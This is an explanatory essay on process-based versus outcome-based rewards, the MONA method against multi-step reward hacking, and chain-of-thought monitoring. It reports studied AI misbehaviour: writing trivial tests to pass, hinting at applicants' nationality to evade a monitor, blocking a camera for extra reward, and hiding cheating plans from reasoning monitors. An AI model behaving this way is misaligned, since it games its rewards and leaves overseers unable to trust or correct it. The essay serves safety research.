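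Supervising steps requires someone who knows what a good step looks like. A program can measure a computer chip's area and power consumption, but only an expert can judge the individual design decisions. Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, so developers will be under pressure to train this way.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

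Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested part of this argument on GSM8K. Besides counting wrong answers, they had people check 200 solutions with right answers from each main model for mistakes in the reasoning. These mistakes matter for oversight because an answer checker can't catch them. For example, one solution to a problem about face masks included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right total.

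All the models came from the same 70-billion-parameter base. The outcome-based approach trained the model on those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer. The process-based approach trained the model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions. Some runs added a reward model trained on either final answers or human step labels. At test time, each system chose among 96 solutions.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
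|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows have nearly the same rate of wrong answers, but the model trained on worked solutions made far fewer hidden mistakes. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters found gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting those that either found gives 31.7% and 18.0%. The two approaches also differ in more than the kind of feedback. One uses reinforcement learning and the other uses imitation, and a worked solution provides hundreds of tokens of guidance, while a final answer provides at most four.

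The last two rows are a better test of step labels, since the same model wrote the solutions and only the reward model changed. Step labels lowered the rate of faulty reasoning by just 0.9 percentage points. When Uesato and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the rate was 3.8% with the process reward model and 3.4% with the outcome reward model. Even a model that had never trained on worked solutions had a rate of only 5.5% when it learned from an outcome reward model instead of directly from the answer check.

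The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check reasoning steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a reward model trained only on final answers can learn to mark down bad steps. "Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" warns that this may not happen in other domains. An assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings by doing so, and a reward model trained on those ratings wouldn't learn to penalize the manipulation. The argument that rewarding the reasoning makes a model easier to oversee matters most in cases like this, which can't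 be tested on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems.

### Taking away the reward for a long-term trick

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking that needs more than one step, with an early action setting up a high reward later. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". When ordinary reinforcement learning chooses step $i$, it tries to maximise

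$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

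In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming request and wrote ten test cases for it. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The first model then wrote the program, and its second reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

Suppose the request is for a program that recognises prime numbers. If all ten tests use numbers that aren't prime, a program that always answers "no" passes every one. With invented scores and $\gamma = 1$, the credit for writing the tests would be:

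| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied numbers | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| No primes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the useless tests, while MONA gives the model no incentive to write them. In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each method assigned credit for them. The setting is rather artificial, though, because they had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

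Scoring every step is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of hacking, because the ordinary run had step rewards too. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* adds the scores of all later steps to a step's credit, which MONA avoids. Uesato and colleagues' process-reward training is closer to MONA because it treated each step as a separate episode.

The source of the approval also matters. In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh woman's finances favourably and an English woman's identical finances with suspicion. MONA prevented this when the approval came from a model that read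 the rewritten text. When a frozen model made the loan decision and the approval was based on how that decision scored, the trained model hinted at nationality again.

*STAIR*'s step values and rollout labels such as Math-Shepherd's also depend on what happens later. They may still be good training signals, but they don't provide the protection MONA is designed to give.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total, and some of the strategies it misses will be good ones. In its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They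 intend it for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

The quality of the overseer's foresight also affects performance. In a simple grid world, an agent could collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. An agent that looked only one step ahead never learned to do this. As the researchers made the overseer's approval noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, looking some intermediate number of steps ahead gave good performance without hacking.

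MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. The programming model could still read its tests and write a program that just lists the expected outputs. The agent also benefits from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good, so steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### When the score changes only the writing

A score on written reasoning trains what the model writes, which may not be what determines its answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most of a language model's reasoning takes place inside the network. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems built from separate parts with understandable roles, such as one that finds studies and another that extracts their results. A list of steps written by a single network looks similar, but the network isn't built from such parts.

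Rewarding the reasoning is most concerning when developers monitor the chain of thought for misbehaviour. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to cheat on a test, a monitor can catch it. Penalising the plan could teach the model not to cheat, but it could also teach the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning. Experiments have found that models can learn to do this and keep misbehaving while their reasoning appears harmless.

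In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model used hints instead. It still used hints in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. Leaving text unscored therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be candid.

In September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and proposes requiring safety documentation before such training continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn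 to evade monitoring. Graders can still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI expects to change the guidelines as it learns more.

Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the chain of thought in some training of recent models, and presented evidence that this had not harmed monitoring. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic has reported similar errors. One of them exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

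### Does self-rewarding avoid the problem?

Self-rewarding doesn't resolve the objection that the score covers only the written reasoning, because it changes only who gives the score. A model that judges its own reasoning reads the same words as any other judge and has no record of the internal computation that produced them. A good rating still makes similar words more likely. The model may even be a worse overseer in one respect, because it could accept shorthand or hints that a person wouldn't understand.

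Majority voting, as in *TTRL*, avoids direct pressure on the reasoning because it compares only final answers. Rewarding self-certainty does put direct pressure on the reasoning, even though no judge reads the text, because every token of the response counts towards the reward. A model might raise that reward by sounding sure and leaving out its doubts, which are some of the most useful things for an overseer to see. Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution can have a similar effect.

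### Private reasoning, solutions and actions

The models in the 2022 study had no private reasoning. The steps they wrote were the solution, and a reader would judge them as a solution. Many current reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter solution, so a developer can score only the solution. DeepSeek did this for R1's helpfulness reward.

Scoring a solution is less open to the objection than scoring a chain of thought. A proof with an invalid step is wrong regardless of how the model arrived at it, so rewarding valid steps rewards what the reader needs. An overseer uses a chain of thought as evidence of what the model is doing and why, and that evidence becomes weaker once the model has been rewarded for making it look right. Scoring only the solution doesn't fully protect this evidence, since the same network writes both parts and training on the solution can still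 change the reasoning.

The case for step rewards is clearest when the steps are actions. Penalising a dangerous search query discourages something that matters in itself, whatever the model's reasons. The overseer still has to recognise the danger, which is harder when a model splits a harmful plan into harmless-looking queries. If later success adds to the credit for each query, training may encourage this splitting. MONA would remove that incentive by withholding that credit, provided the overseer scores each query before seeing what it leads to.

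Some safety methods score the model's written reasoning. *ARMOR*, for example, directly rewards what the model writes about the user's intent. The *SaRO* experiments suggest that such writing affects behaviour, but reasoning can affect an answer without revealing everything else that influenced it. Developers can reasonably reward this reasoning to make a model safer, but they should be cautious about also using it to check whether the model is safe.
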